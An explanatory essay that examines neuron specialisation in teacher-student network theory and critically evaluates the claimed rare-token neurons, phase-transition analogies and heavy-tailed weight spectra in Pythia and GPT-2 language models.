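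At the end of the second stage, the student's neurons are mixtures of the teacher's neurons, and the overlaps between the two are all still small and follow a bell curve. The student's neurons all differ from one another, unlike the nearly identical neurons at the plateau in a narrow network, but none has specialised. The loss has already had one or two large drops by this point. If the activation function has only linear and quadratic parts, the loss falls to zero without any neuron specialising.

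### How an overlap takes off

The exponent r, the lowest power above 2 in the activation function's expansion, determines when the third stage begins. It is 3 for tanh, 4 for ReLU, and 4 for GELU, which GPT-2 and Pythia use.

Zhou and colleagues follow ω, the largest overlap of a student neuron with any teacher neuron. Ignoring the noise from individual examples, it grows as

ω′ = c ω^(r−1)

where ω′ is the rate of growth and c depends on the learning rate, the activation function and the size of the network. For tanh this is ω′ = cω², and the time to grow from one value to another is the difference between their reciprocals, divided by c. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 takes (10 − 2)/c, or 8/c. Going from 0.5 to 1 takes (2 − 1)/c, or 1/c. The first part of the climb takes eight times as long as the second.

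| Growth law | Applies to | Time from 0.1 to 0.5 | Time from 0.5 to 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω′ = cω | Escape from the plateau, narrow network | 1.6/c | 0.7/c | 2.3 |
| ω′ = cω² | Wide network, tanh | 8/c | 1/c | 8 |
| ω′ = cω³ | Wide network, ReLU or GELU | 48/c | 1.5/c | 32 |

The table overstates how fast growth finishes, because growth slows as the student approaches the teacher. Zhou and colleagues' equation for this last stage becomes ω′ = c(ω² − ω⁴) if all neurons climb together and only the cubic part matters. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 then takes 8.4/c, and going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 1.8/c. The climb still speeds up sharply, but the ratio of the two times is closer to five than to eight.

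The wait is long because the starting overlaps are small. The best of a student neuron's k overlaps starts at about √(log k / k), the head start that chance provides. Putting this into the growth law gives a waiting time, at a fixed learning rate, proportional to

k^(1+r/2) / (log k)^((r−2)/2)

The wait before specialisation scales as k^2.5/√(log k) for tanh and k³/log k for ReLU. Doubling both the width (from 280 to 560) and the number of inputs makes the wait about 5.3 times as long for tanh and 7.1 times for ReLU.

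The estimate assumes that the largest overlaps keep growing instead of cancelling or reversing, which Zhou and colleagues checked numerically but didn't prove. In simulations with r from 3 to 6 and networks of up to k = d = 560, the start of specialisation followed the formula closely.

### Why noise doesn't delay it more

The close match was surprising because the formula ignores noise. Each training step uses a single example, so the weights also move at random, which tends to shrink an overlap. If noise limited the learning rate in the obvious way, the waiting time would grow as k^r/(log k)^(r−2), which is k⁴/(log k)² for ReLU.

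Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by what they call quadratic shielding. Much of the noise comes from the linear and quadratic parts of the output, which the student has already learned. When a random step disturbs these parts, later steps soon undo the errors, before they can much affect the slow growth of individual overlaps. For ReLU, Zhou and colleagues estimate that shielding raises the highest usable learning rate by a factor of about 75.

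To test this, they trained 16 copies of a student from the same starting weights on different streams of examples and measured how far the overlaps drifted apart. Over short periods the drift matched the full amount of noise, and over longer periods it matched the much smaller amount that shielding predicts. But shielding doesn't change how the noise-limited waiting time grows with network size, so at a fixed learning rate, the wait in a large enough network should be longer than the simulations suggest.

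The activation function also affects the outcome of specialisation. The nonlinear part of ReLU is symmetric, so a student neuron can point in the same direction as a teacher neuron or in exactly the opposite one, and both directions reduce the loss equally at first. Neurons that point the wrong way leave the student with a permanent error. Tanh students end up correctly aligned. Wide ReLU networks specialise more clearly than the narrow ones Goldt studied, though not always in the right direction.

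### A transition, or fast growth after a long wait?

By one standard test, specialisation in these wide networks resembles a phase transition, because it sharpens as the network grows. Once an overlap is no longer tiny, growing from one fixed value to another takes a number of steps proportional to k², but the wait before this growth increases faster than k². For ReLU, the ratio of the waiting time to the growth time increases as k/log k. By the theory's formula, the best overlap starts at roughly 0.2 when k and d are both 560, and at roughly 0.1 when both are 3,000. Under the simple growth law, a ReLU neuron's overlap spends about six times as long below 0.5 as above it in the smaller network, and about thirty times as long in the larger one. In the limit of large networks, a plot of overlap against time divided by the length of the wait would show a step.

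But the curve looks like a step only on that rescaled plot. The climb takes about four times as many training steps each time the network's width doubles. The overlap passes through every value between its starting point and 1, and no quantity reaches a critical value when the loss drops.

The timing of specialisation also depends on the starting weights, as expected if training amplifies initial differences. Zhou and colleagues started one student from the teacher's weights plus random noise, so each student neuron already partly matched a teacher neuron. A few equations then described all of training, with no separate onset of specialisation.

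Neurons in the same network need not specialise at the same time. The largest of 560 random overlaps is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean, and it varies by about 10% between neurons. With ReLU, the wait before an overlap grows rapidly depends on the inverse square of that starting value. If the neurons grew independently, their waits would therefore differ by roughly 20%, and this difference can be longer than the rapid growth itself. Each neuron's overlap could then rise suddenly while the number of specialised neurons rose much more gradually.

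"Fast growth after a long wait" is therefore the better description of a training run. This holds whether or not the same network has an equilibrium transition in the amount of data, which is disputed at these widths. Barbier and colleagues calculate that it does, while Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, find that the transition disappears in an approximate calculation for ReLU students.

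### What the models leave out

All these models use random noise as input, which lacks the structure of language. In language, some words and patterns are thousands of times as common as others. A rare pattern gives its neurons a weak signal, so its λ or c should be small and its neurons should take a long time to escape. Escapes should therefore happen at different times, and the resulting drops in loss could add up to a smooth curve.

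The models also have no attention and only one hidden layer, and the teacher never changes. In a transformer, the layers below a neuron are still learning, so the direction it is slowly lining up with may change before the neuron specialises.

The theory covers plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so it may take relatively large steps where gradients are small. Natural gradient descent can remove a plateau entirely, but Adam is a much cruder correction, and its effect on the plateau's length is an open question here.

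Finally, the committee machine's output weights are fixed, and Zhou and colleagues leave trained output weights and deeper networks to future work. Neurons with large output weights should learn faster and so escape earlier than their neighbours. Trained output weights can also change sign, which would let a ReLU-like neuron pointing the wrong way correct part of its error.

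## Rare-token neurons in language models

In the exactly solvable models, a rare pattern gives its neurons a weak signal, so those neurons should specialise late. Rare words are among the many rare patterns in language, so they are a sensible place to look for specialisation in a real model. Liu and colleagues studied them for a different reason in the May 2025 study that describes a "homogeneous initial state". Language models predict rare words badly, while children can learn a word after hearing it a few times. One theory of memory explains this with two brain systems, a slow one that absorbs regularities and a fast one that stores single events. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model develops something similar during training.

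### Measuring influence

They worked with Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes. In each model they examined only the last MLP layer, because its output goes straight into the step that produces the token probabilities. They used mean ablation on one neuron at a time. A neuron's influence is the average size of the change in loss that this causes:

influence = average over tokens of |loss with the neuron fixed − loss of the intact model|

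Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had used the same measure in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* on 25,600 tokens of C4, a large collection of web text. Liu and colleagues used 25,088 tokens of C4.

The formula takes the absolute value for each token before averaging, so influence doesn't show whether a neuron helps. Suppose fixing a neuron raises the loss by 0.1 on half of the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half. The neuron's influence is 0.1, although the average loss doesn't change. In a follow-up, *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) writes influence as the absolute difference between two losses, with no average over tokens in the formula. If those losses are already averages over tokens, the neuron in this example has an influence of 0.

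To focus on rare tokens, the May study kept only tokens that fell below the 50th percentile of frequency in the training data and that a spell-checker recognised as English words. How rare these tokens are depends on what the percentile counts. If it counts entries in the vocabulary, half of the roughly 50,000 tokens fall below the cut-off, and most of them are very rare. If it counts running text, even fairly common words such as "window" qualify as rare, because about a hundred words make up half of ordinary English text. Liu's follow-up uses the same percentile to get rare and common groups of equal size, which suggests that it counts running text.

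### The ranked curve in Pythia-410M

Pythia-410M has 4,096 neurons in its last layer. Their ranked curve for rare tokens, which plots influence against rank on logarithmic axes, has three stretches:

1. A top group of highly influential neurons, which Liu and colleagues call the plateau. It contains 1.7% of the layer, or about 70 neurons.
2. A straight line, with about 10.9% of the layer, or 450 neurons. The caption misprints this share, but the other two leave 10.9%.
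3. A steep fall, with the remaining 87.4%, or about 3,580 neurons. Each of these has almost no influence.

A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

log(influence) = β − κ log(rank)

The slope κ measures how unequal the neurons' influence is. Liu's follow-up gives a κ of 1.84 for common tokens. At that slope, the first neuron has 69 times the influence of the tenth and about 4,800 times that of the hundredth.

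The top group differs from the other neurons in its distance from this line, δ, which is the logarithm of a neuron's actual influence minus the logarithm that the power law predicts. In Liu's follow-up, the top neurons have a δ above 0.5, which means at least 65% more influence than predicted. Despite its name, the plateau slopes, running roughly parallel to the power-law line and slightly above it.

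The size of the top group is less certain than the percentages suggest. In the May study's plot of δ late in training, only the first 20 or so neurons are well above the line, compared with 70 by the percentages. The border between the straight line and the steep fall is at about rank 516 by the percentages, but at a log rank of 5 (rank 148) in the text. The two ranks may come from different models, since the Pythia and GPT-2 models have layers of different widths.

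### What changes during training

Liu and colleagues plotted δ at several checkpoints. Early in training, δ is close to zero for about the first 55 neurons, so a single power law describes them all. At later steps the first four neurons have risen above the power-law line, and by late in training the first 20 have. Liu and colleagues describe the rise as gradual, and it is most pronounced late in training.

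The curve would be flat if all the neurons had equal influence. It follows a power law instead, so influence was already unequal at the earliest checkpoint in the plot. The slope determines how unequal it was, but a plot of δ can't show the slope because δ is the distance from the sloping line.

Ranking neurons by influence produces a downward slope even if they differ only by chance. If the influences were the absolute values of 4,096 random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the largest would be about 1.5 times the fiftieth largest. That curve is nearly straight on logarithmic axes over the first 55 ranks, so its δ would also be close to zero. With κ at 1.84, the largest would be over 1,300 times the fiftieth largest. The early slope would show which case is closer to the truth, and Pythia's step-0 checkpoints would show the curve before any training.

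A ranked curve also does not identify the neuron at each rank, so the most influential neuron at one checkpoint could be ordinary at the next without the curve changing. A rising top group shows that influence is becoming more concentrated, but researchers would have to follow individual neurons across checkpoints to show that particular neurons specialise.

The evidence about training must come mainly from Pythia. The May study describes the three stretches as developing "throughout training" across the GPT-2 family, but Biderman and colleagues list only one checkpoint for each released GPT-2 model. Checkpoints exist for replicas of GPT-2 Small and Medium that the Mistral project trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Michaelov and colleagues used these checkpoints at steps from 0 to 400,000. For GPT-2 Large and XL, researchers can study only the end of training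 from the released weights.

The description of the GPT-2 results is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. It describes an "initial" plateau of low influence and a final rapid decay at high influence, whereas in Pythia-410M the plateau contains the most influential neurons. "Initial" may refer to one end of a curve and not to the start of training.

Liu's follow-up is more cautious. It lists the way these neurons develop during training among the things that it does not establish.

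### Changing definitions

Liu and colleagues returned to these neurons in a preprint of September 2025, and two related papers appeared at the NeurIPS conference that year. The three fullest versions differ in what they count as rare and in how large the top group is:

| | Liu and colleagues, May | Liu and colleagues, September | Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Below the 50th percentile | Below the 15th percentile, without the very rarest | Below the 50th percentile (main text); fewer than 100 occurrences (appendix) |
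| Top group | 1.7% of neurons | About 1% | 15–20 neurons |
| Top group for common tokens | – | None | None |
| Clustering score, rare-token neurons | – | 0.27–0.39 | 0.03–0.11 |
| Clustering score, random neurons | – | 0.15–0.19 | 0.04–0.09 |

The September preprint also excludes the rarest tokens, because they gave noisy and inconsistent results. Its findings therefore apply to moderately rare tokens. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so the preprint estimates that model's token frequencies from OpenWebText.

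The most useful addition in September was a comparison with common tokens. Only the ranked curve for rare tokens has a top group. This is better evidence of specialisation than the rare-token curve alone, because it makes it less likely that the method produced the top group.

The new cut-off complicates the comparison, however, because tokens between the 15th and 50th percentiles counted as rare in May and common in September. Liu and colleagues report that the pattern stays much the same at several cut-offs. Both results can be right if the rarest tokens produce the top group and the most frequent ones dominate the common set. Plotting a separate curve for each frequency band would show where the top group disappears.

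The follow-up's two definitions of "rare" can't both apply to the same sample. Its appendix defines a token as rare if it appears fewer than 100 times in OpenWebText, which has about nine billion tokens. Even if every token in GPT-2's vocabulary were that rare, together they would make up only about 14 of the 25,088 sampled tokens. The appendix describes a different design that pairs each rare token with a common one of similar length and grammatical role, with each pair appearing in 20 contexts.

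For common tokens, Liu reports that the power law explains 94% of the variation in log influence and that 95% of neurons are within 0.1 of the line. If the fit covers the whole ranking, both can be true only if the other 5% of neurons miss the line by a factor of about seven. Those neurons are probably at the bottom of the ranking. In the abstract of the other NeurIPS paper, Liu and colleagues do describe a stretch of rapid decay for common tokens, although Liu's follow-up calls the common-token curve a pure power law.

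### Do the neurons work together?

In the May study, Liu and colleagues claim that rare-token neurons fire together and tend not to fire with other neurons. To test this, they divided the rare-token neurons into those that boost rare tokens and those that suppress them, then compared activations across many pieces of text. The main text gives an average cosine similarity of 0.41 within each group, against 0.03 for random neurons. The appendix gives correlations between activations in five models, and the highest average within a group is 0.052.

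Part of the gap might arise because correlation subtracts each neuron's average activation first and cosine similarity doesn't. Suppose one neuron's activations on four tokens are 3, 1, 3, 1 and another's are 3, 3, 1, 1. The correlation is 0, because knowing one neuron's activation doesn't help to predict the other's. The cosine similarity is 0.8, because both are always positive. A similarity of 0.41 could therefore mean that many rare-token neurons are usually active, which is much less interesting than if they fired on the same tokens.

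The correlation evidence is weak. In GPT-2 Small, the boosting neurons have an average correlation of 0.017, the same as random neurons. In GPT-2 Large, they average 0.004, compared with 0.012 for random neurons. Correlations between rare-token neurons and random ones range from −0.004 to 0.006, which is what one would expect of unrelated neurons and doesn't suggest avoidance.

Every version reports that the activations of rare-token neurons have a lower effective dimension than those of random neurons. Effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how a group's activations vary, divided by the number of neurons. In the September preprint, it is 0.72–0.81 for rare-token neurons and 0.82–0.90 for random ones. The May appendix uses a different formula, and both groups of rare-token neurons have lower values than random neurons in all five models.

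Neurons can have a lower effective dimension without being coordinated. If 50 neurons fire independently, 30 with a variance of 1 and 20 with a variance of 0.05, the first 30 account for over 95% of the total variance, so the effective dimension by the September definition is 30 out of 50, or 0.6. With equal variances, it would be 0.96. Mean ablation changes the loss more when a neuron's activation varies a lot, so ranking by influence may pick out a group with a few very variable members. Rescaling every neuron to the same variance before the calculation would rule out this explanation.

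The weights give somewhat better support. In all five models, suppressing neurons overlap with each other more than random neurons do, with averages of 0.09 to 0.17. But boosting and suppressing neurons overlap with each other about as much as they do within their own groups. In Pythia-70M, the average overlap is 0.141 among boosting neurons, 0.165 among suppressing neurons and 0.146 between the two. The two labels therefore don't seem to correspond to two separate groups of weights.

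### Scattered neurons and ordinary attention

The later versions test whether the rare-token neurons form modules, meaning clusters that fire together, and conclude that the neurons are "spatially distributed". This phrase can't refer to position in the layer, which is arbitrary because of permutation symmetry.

The modularity analysis treats each rare-token neuron as a point in a network and connects two neurons strongly if their activations are closely related. An algorithm then divides the network into communities. The modularity score is the share of connection strength inside communities minus the share expected by chance. A score near zero means no clustering.

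In the September preprint, rare-token neurons score 0.27–0.39 and random neurons score 0.15–0.19. The rare-token neurons score at least 1.5 times as high in every model, but Liu and colleagues find the difference significant only in Pythia-2.8B and interpret the overall pattern as a lack of clustering. The preprint's text attributes two of the scores to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, while its table lists them under the 1B and 1.4B models. In Liu's follow-up, the two groups score about the same. GPT-2 XL appears in both papers, and its scores for rare-token and random neurons are 0.27 and 0.18 in the preprint and 0.07–0.11 and 0.09 in the follow-up.

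The two papers measure the strength of a connection differently, so their scores needn't match. The preprint uses mutual information, which is never negative. The follow-up uses correlations, which can be negative, and leaves out the weak ones. The change in method could explain why all the scores fell, but it leaves open which result is the better guide to whether the neurons cluster.

Even a reliable score wouldn't answer the main question, which is whether rare-token neurons form a module. The network in the preprint contains only these neurons, so the score shows whether they split into smaller clusters among themselves. If they all fired together as one tight module, the algorithm could put them all in one community, which would contain 100% of the connection strength. The share expected by chance would also be 100%, so the score would be zero. To test whether they are a module, the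 network would need to include the rest of the layer.

The results on attention are more consistent. If particular heads sent information about rare tokens to the rare-token neurons, removing one of those heads should have a large effect. In Pythia-410M, removing the most important head reduced the neurons' activation by 7.8%, compared with 7.1% for a random head and 42.1% for all the heads in a layer. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 8.2%, 7.4% and 45.3%. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were also similar, with a correlation of 0.89.

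The preprint and the follow-up report the same correlation with the same margin of error, although they define "rare" differently. They also differ on which heads were removed. The preprint lists the two layers before the last MLP, while the follow-up's appendix gives layers 20–30. That range doesn't fit Pythia-410M, which has only 24 layers, and falls in the middle of GPT-2 XL, which has 48. The claim that there is no dedicated head is plausible, but a single clear account of the experiment would make it more convincing.

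### Other reasons for high influence

A last-layer neuron can change the loss without favouring any particular token. Before the model calculates its predictions, LayerNorm rescales the final vector to a standard size. If a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that has little direct effect on the predictions, the rescaling shrinks everything else and the model becomes less confident.

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Small, which they call entropy neurons, that write almost entirely to about a dozen of the model's 768 directions. Those directions have almost no direct effect on the output. When the researchers fixed neurons' activations at their means, randomly chosen neurons had about the same effect on the loss whether the LayerNorm scale was held constant or allowed to change, but some entropy neurons lost most of their effect when it was held constant.

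One of these neurons hedges the model's predictions, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right and preventing a very high loss when it is confidently wrong. These increases and decreases partly cancel in the average loss but add up in the influence measure. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium reduced the entropy (spread) of its predictions by over 3% but changed the average loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, ablating them affected neither. Models are wrong more often about rare words, so a hedging neuron could have an especially large influence on rare-word predictions without being specialised for them.

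Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons closer to those Liu and colleagues describe, in the last layer of Pythia-410M. These token frequency neurons shift every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. As one of them becomes more active, it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as a correction, since the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur. The neuron favours all rare tokens at once, as a way of adjusting the model's confidence.

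Confidence may also explain why some influential neurons fire together. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes 27 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, including four that Stolfo and colleagues had studied as entropy neurons. Five of the 27 fire together almost perfectly in some contexts. Any two of these five both fire on at least 91% of the tokens on which either does. Balogh points out that two unrelated neurons would overlap by about 90% if each fired on 95% of tokens, so only the highest values, up to 99.8%, are clearly more than coincidence. The group becomes active when the context leaves the next token unclear, which happens with common words too.

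Such a small group would barely affect Liu and colleagues' averages. A group of 50 neurons has 1,225 pairs, and five neurons form only ten of them. Even perfect correlation among the five would raise the average by only 0.008. The neurons in the top group may therefore be more coordinated than the averages suggest, in several small sets whose roles relate more to confidence than to rarity.

### Limits and independent tests

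Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the last layer, although other layers probably help process rare tokens. Balogh looked for similar structure in GPT-2 Small's other 11 layers and found nothing comparable, so findings from the last layer may not apply to the others. Liu and colleagues also describe ablation as a proxy that is less rigorous than more principled methods. Ablating one neuron at a time can miss a function that several neurons share.

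No independent group seems to have repeated the neuron measurements. The nearest test is *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), who cite this work and ask whether models process rare and common words differently. In their copying task, a model sees a series of random words, later sees the first five again, and has to give the word that followed them. All the words in a series come from the same frequency band, and the task is the same in each band. The rarest band had too few suitable words for the main analysis, so they examined it separately.

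Makou and colleagues searched five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that are enough to do a task. They ran the search three times per model for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. However, connections found for only one band also helped with the others, and in the four larger models, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They call this apparent specialisation "phantom specialization".

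They also checked that their method could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and in the six models where separate parts handled the two rules, the method detected the specialisation.

These results are compatible with the existence of rare-token neurons. Each MLP layer counts as a single unit in the circuits, so the method can't detect differences between the neurons inside it. Copying a word already in the text is also a different task from predicting a rare word from its context.

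The same transfer test would be useful for neurons, though. Liu and colleagues rank neurons separately for rare and common tokens and compare the shapes of the two curves, but the same neurons could be at the top of both. To show that these neurons specialise in rare tokens, one would also measure how much the top group from the rare-token ranking influences common tokens.

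## Power laws, criticality and percolation as descriptions of neurons

Even if a small group of neurons does specialise in rare tokens, calling the change a phase transition requires a further argument, and researchers have offered three. Liu and colleagues compare the ranked influence curve to a free energy, and they also treat power laws and heavy-tailed weights as signs of a system near a critical point. A separate study of small image classifiers treats correlated neurons as a network that suddenly becomes connected.

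### A break in the second derivative

A second-order transition shows up as a jump in the second derivative of the free energy. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, substituting the equilibrium magnetisation into the formula for the free energy per atom gives, apart from a smooth term, 0 above the threshold temperature J and −¾(J − T)²/T below it. Both expressions have zero value and zero slope at T = J, but the second derivative jumps from −1.5/J to 0 as T rises past J.

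Liu and colleagues see a similar mark on their curve of log influence against log rank. Their argument has three steps:

1. At a second-order transition, the first derivative of the free energy is continuous and the second derivative jumps.
2. At the border between the straight line and the steep fall, the slope of the ranked curve is continuous, but its rate of change seems to jump.
3. The border may therefore be a phase transition.

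They hedge this, calling the transition "possible" and its mark "analogous" to the one in physics. In their conclusion they are firmer, reporting "evidence of a phase transition between regimes". Liu and colleagues' September 2025 preprint omits the argument.

The comparison with a phase transition is more than a visual resemblance only if one quantity in the layer corresponds to the free energy, another to the temperature, and an infinite-size limit exists.

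In this analogy, log influence takes the place of the free energy. The free energy describes the whole magnet, and its first and second derivatives with respect to temperature give the entropy and the heat capacity, so a jump in the second derivative is a jump in a measurable quantity. Each point on the influence curve, however, describes a single neuron, and the slope between two points doesn't correspond to any known property of the model.

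In this analogy, a neuron's rank takes the place of temperature. An experimenter can set a magnet's temperature and the whole magnet responds, but rank is a label that researchers assign by sorting the neurons after measuring them, so nobody can set it for a whole layer. The neurons on both sides of the border also exist in the same layer at the same time. Two phases can coexist at a first-order transition, as ice and water do, but not at a continuous transition, where they become identical at the threshold.

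The analogy has no counterpart to the infinite-size limit that physicists use to define a phase transition. Liu and colleagues find the same three stretches in models of several sizes, but they don't test whether the break gets sharper in wider layers. They report that it becomes better defined later in training, which is reasonable evidence that training produces it, but training a layer for longer doesn't make it a larger system.

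The way they measured the slope can make a jump in the first derivative look like a jump in the second. They calculate the slope at rank r from the neurons at ranks r and 2.7r. Suppose the true curve had a kink at rank 400, where its slope changed from −1 to −3. The measured slope would be −1 below rank 147, where both neurons are before the kink, and −3 above rank 400, where both are after it. In between, it would change steadily from −1 to −3. The measured slope would therefore be continuous, but its rate of change would jump at ranks 147 and 400, which is the reported mark.

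This may also explain part of the gap between the study's two positions of the border, ranks 516 and 148. A kink at rank 516 would start to affect the measured slope at rank 190.

### A bend without a transition

One can construct a layer that has no transition to see how much of the curve's shape needs a special explanation. Each of its 4,096 neurons gets a random influence drawn from a lognormal distribution, which means the logarithm of the influence follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Lognormal distributions arise when many independent factors multiply, as bell curves arise when they add. A lognormal is a natural guess because a neuron's influence is roughly the product of how much its activation varies, how long its output weights are and how sensitive the loss is to their direction.

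Sorting the neurons gives these typical values:

| Rank | Log influence, relative to the average | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61σ | – |
| 10 | 2.83σ | 0.78σ |
| 100 | 1.97σ | 0.86σ |
| 1,000 | 0.69σ | 1.28σ |
| 4,096 | −3.61σ | 4.30σ |

Between ranks 1 and 100, the logarithm falls by about 0.8σ for each tenfold increase in rank, so the curve is nearly straight on logarithmic axes. It falls by 1.3σ over the next tenfold increase and by 4.3σ over the final fourfold increase, which looks like a steep fall after a straight line. But no neuron in this layer has a special role, and no rank is critical. The slope steepens smoothly, from 0.32σ per e-fold increase in rank at rank 10 to 0.61σ at rank 516 and 1.25σ at rank 2,048.

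Liu and colleagues placed their borders with a change-point algorithm, which divides a curve into pieces. Depending on its settings, such an algorithm can also return borders for a smooth curve like this one. Liu and colleagues checked the borders by eye as well, but a person would probably see a bend in the lognormal curve too.

The example doesn't show that real influences are lognormal. To match the slope of 1.84 that Liu's follow-up reports for common tokens, σ would have to be about 5, which means influence would change by a factor of about 150 per standard deviation. The measured bend could also be sharper than a lognormal's. Researchers could check this by fitting a lognormal distribution to the measured influences and comparing the two curves near the border.

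The lognormal layer also lacks the raised top group. A straight line through ranks 70 and 516 gives a log influence of 4.2σ for the top neuron, but its typical value is 3.6σ. The top neurons therefore fall below the line, whereas those in Pythia-410M rise above it. So chance can produce the feature that Liu and colleagues compare to a phase transition, but not the raised top group.

### Critical points that systems find by themselves

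A system at a critical point has no typical scale. In a magnet at its threshold temperature, patches of aligned atoms come in all sizes, and their sizes follow a power law. Reaching a critical point usually requires precise tuning, such as setting the magnet's temperature exactly. In 1987, the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems reach one without tuning, which is called self-organised criticality, and illustrated the idea with a sandpile. As grains fall on it one at a time, the pile steepens until it is about to slide, and avalanches of all sizes then keep it there.

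The middle of the influence curve follows a power law, and the weights of the rare-token neurons have heavy tails. Liu and colleagues interpret both as signs of self-organised criticality and suggest that these neurons "operate closer to this critical regime".

Critical systems produce power laws, but power laws can have other causes, so finding one does not establish criticality. The straight part of the curve is also short. The study's percentages place it between ranks 70 and 516 in Pythia-410M, a sevenfold range, while its plot of slopes is steady from about rank 7 to rank 148, a twentyfold range. Many curves look straight over such a range. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, point out that lognormal distributions and power laws with an exponential cut-off can be indistinguishable from power laws in practice.

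### Heavy-tailed weights

The argument from weights relies on a theory from Martin and Mahoney's *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A weight matrix W stretches its inputs more in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of these stretches, and together they form the spectrum.

If the weights are random, the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has sharp edges. For a matrix W with 3,072 rows and 768 columns of independent random numbers with variance 1, nearly all the eigenvalues of WᵀW divided by the number of rows are between 0.25 and 2.25.

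Training changes the spectrum. Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. In one layer, most of the 500 eigenvalues still followed the random law, with an edge at about 3.5, but a few lay beyond it, at values up to 25. In AlexNet, a much larger classifier from 2012, the spectrum had no clear edge. The number of eigenvalues near a value λ fell off roughly as λ^(−α), with α from 2.25 to 3.02 in the three layers they examined. They interpret the separate eigenvalues in LeNet5 as signal distinct from noise, and the heavy tail in AlexNet as a sign of correlations at every scale.

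The theory sorts spectra into "5+1 phases of training", from "random-like" to "heavy-tailed", plus a pathological state called rank collapse. These phases are types of spectrum and need not have sharp transitions between them. When Martin and Mahoney trained a small version of AlexNet with batch sizes from 500 down to 2, the spectra varied continuously from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images improved as batch size decreased. An analogy with self-organised criticality inspired the theory, but Martin and Mahoney don't derive the link.

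Liu and colleagues apply the theory to small groups of neurons instead of whole layers. They calculate the spectrum of a group's weight vectors and estimate α from it with the Hill estimator. The estimator divides each of the k largest eigenvalues by the smallest of the k and takes the natural logarithm of each ratio. The estimate of α is 1 divided by the average of these logarithms. For the eigenvalues 8, 4, 2 and 1, the logarithms are 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Their average is 1.04, so α is 0.96. A lower α means a heavier tail.

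These are the exponents in the May study, in order of the length of the weight vectors:

| Model | Entries per weight vector | Neurons that boost rare tokens | Neurons that suppress them | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 6.37 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2.12 | 1.57 | 6.74 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 3.80 | 3.43 | 7.56 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 3.30 | 1.84 | 8.31 |
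| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 2.01 | 1.68 | 9.33 |

Rare-token neurons have lower exponents than random neurons in every model. The gap opens after an initial phase of training and then persists, although the values fluctuate. Liu and colleagues use the theory's threshold of 2, below which an exponent indicates specialisation and self-organised criticality. Only the suppressing neurons in the three GPT-2 models fall below it, and no group in Pythia does.

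An exponent of 2 has a different meaning in a later version of the theory. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) describe an exponent of exactly 2 as typical of ideally trained layers and as an apparent boundary between layers that generalise and layers that overfit. A layer below 2 may be slightly overfitted. They find exponents between 2 and 6 in 80–90% of layers. On this reading, the Pythia values are ordinary, and the GPT-2 values below 2 are a possible defect.

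Both papers by Liu and colleagues also print the formula without adding 1 to the result, as *AlphaPruning* (2024), which they follow in other respects, does. The 1 is needed because the Hill average measures how fast the chance of exceeding λ falls, and the exponent for that chance is one lower than the α in λ^(−α). If Liu and colleagues also left out the 1 when calculating their values, the lowest value corresponds to an α of 2.57, and none of the groups is below 2.

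### What 50 eigenvalues can show

The May study's table of correlations uses groups of 50 neurons. If the spectra come from the same groups, each has only 50 eigenvalues, perhaps half of them in the tail. The relative error of a Hill estimate from k independent values is about 1/√k, or 20% for 25 values. This is only a rough guide, because eigenvalues of one matrix aren't independent. On that basis, the gap between the estimates of 4.30 and 6.37 in Pythia-70M is about 1.3 times its uncertainty, and the gap between 2.01 and 9.33 in GPT-2 XL is nearly four times its uncertainty. Rare-token neurons probably have a different spectrum, at least in the larger GPT-2 models.

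It is less clear that the difference has anything to do with power laws. Martin and Mahoney warn that their power-law estimator works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5. The exponents for all five random groups fall outside this range, as do those for three of the four rare-token groups in Pythia.

The values for random neurons also rise steadily with the length of the weight vectors, as one would expect from vectors with no power law. For 50 random vectors with 512 entries, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the eigenvalues between 0.47 and 1.72 times their average. With 1,600 entries, the range narrows to between 0.68 and 1.38. The ratios between eigenvalues are then closer to 1, so their logarithms are smaller and the Hill exponent is higher. An exponent of 9.33 therefore probably reflects mostly the shape of the matrix, not a tail.

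One possible reason for rare-token neurons' lower exponents is that their weights overlap, by 0.165 on average among the suppressing neurons in Pythia-70M. If 50 such vectors had equal lengths, the largest eigenvalue would be at least 1 + 49 × 0.165 = 9.1 times the average eigenvalue. In a tail of 25 eigenvalues, this outlier could lower a Hill exponent from 4 to about 3. Martin and Mahoney's theory treats an isolated large eigenvalue as a "spike", which is typical of small, old networks like LeNet5 rather than heavy-tailed ones.

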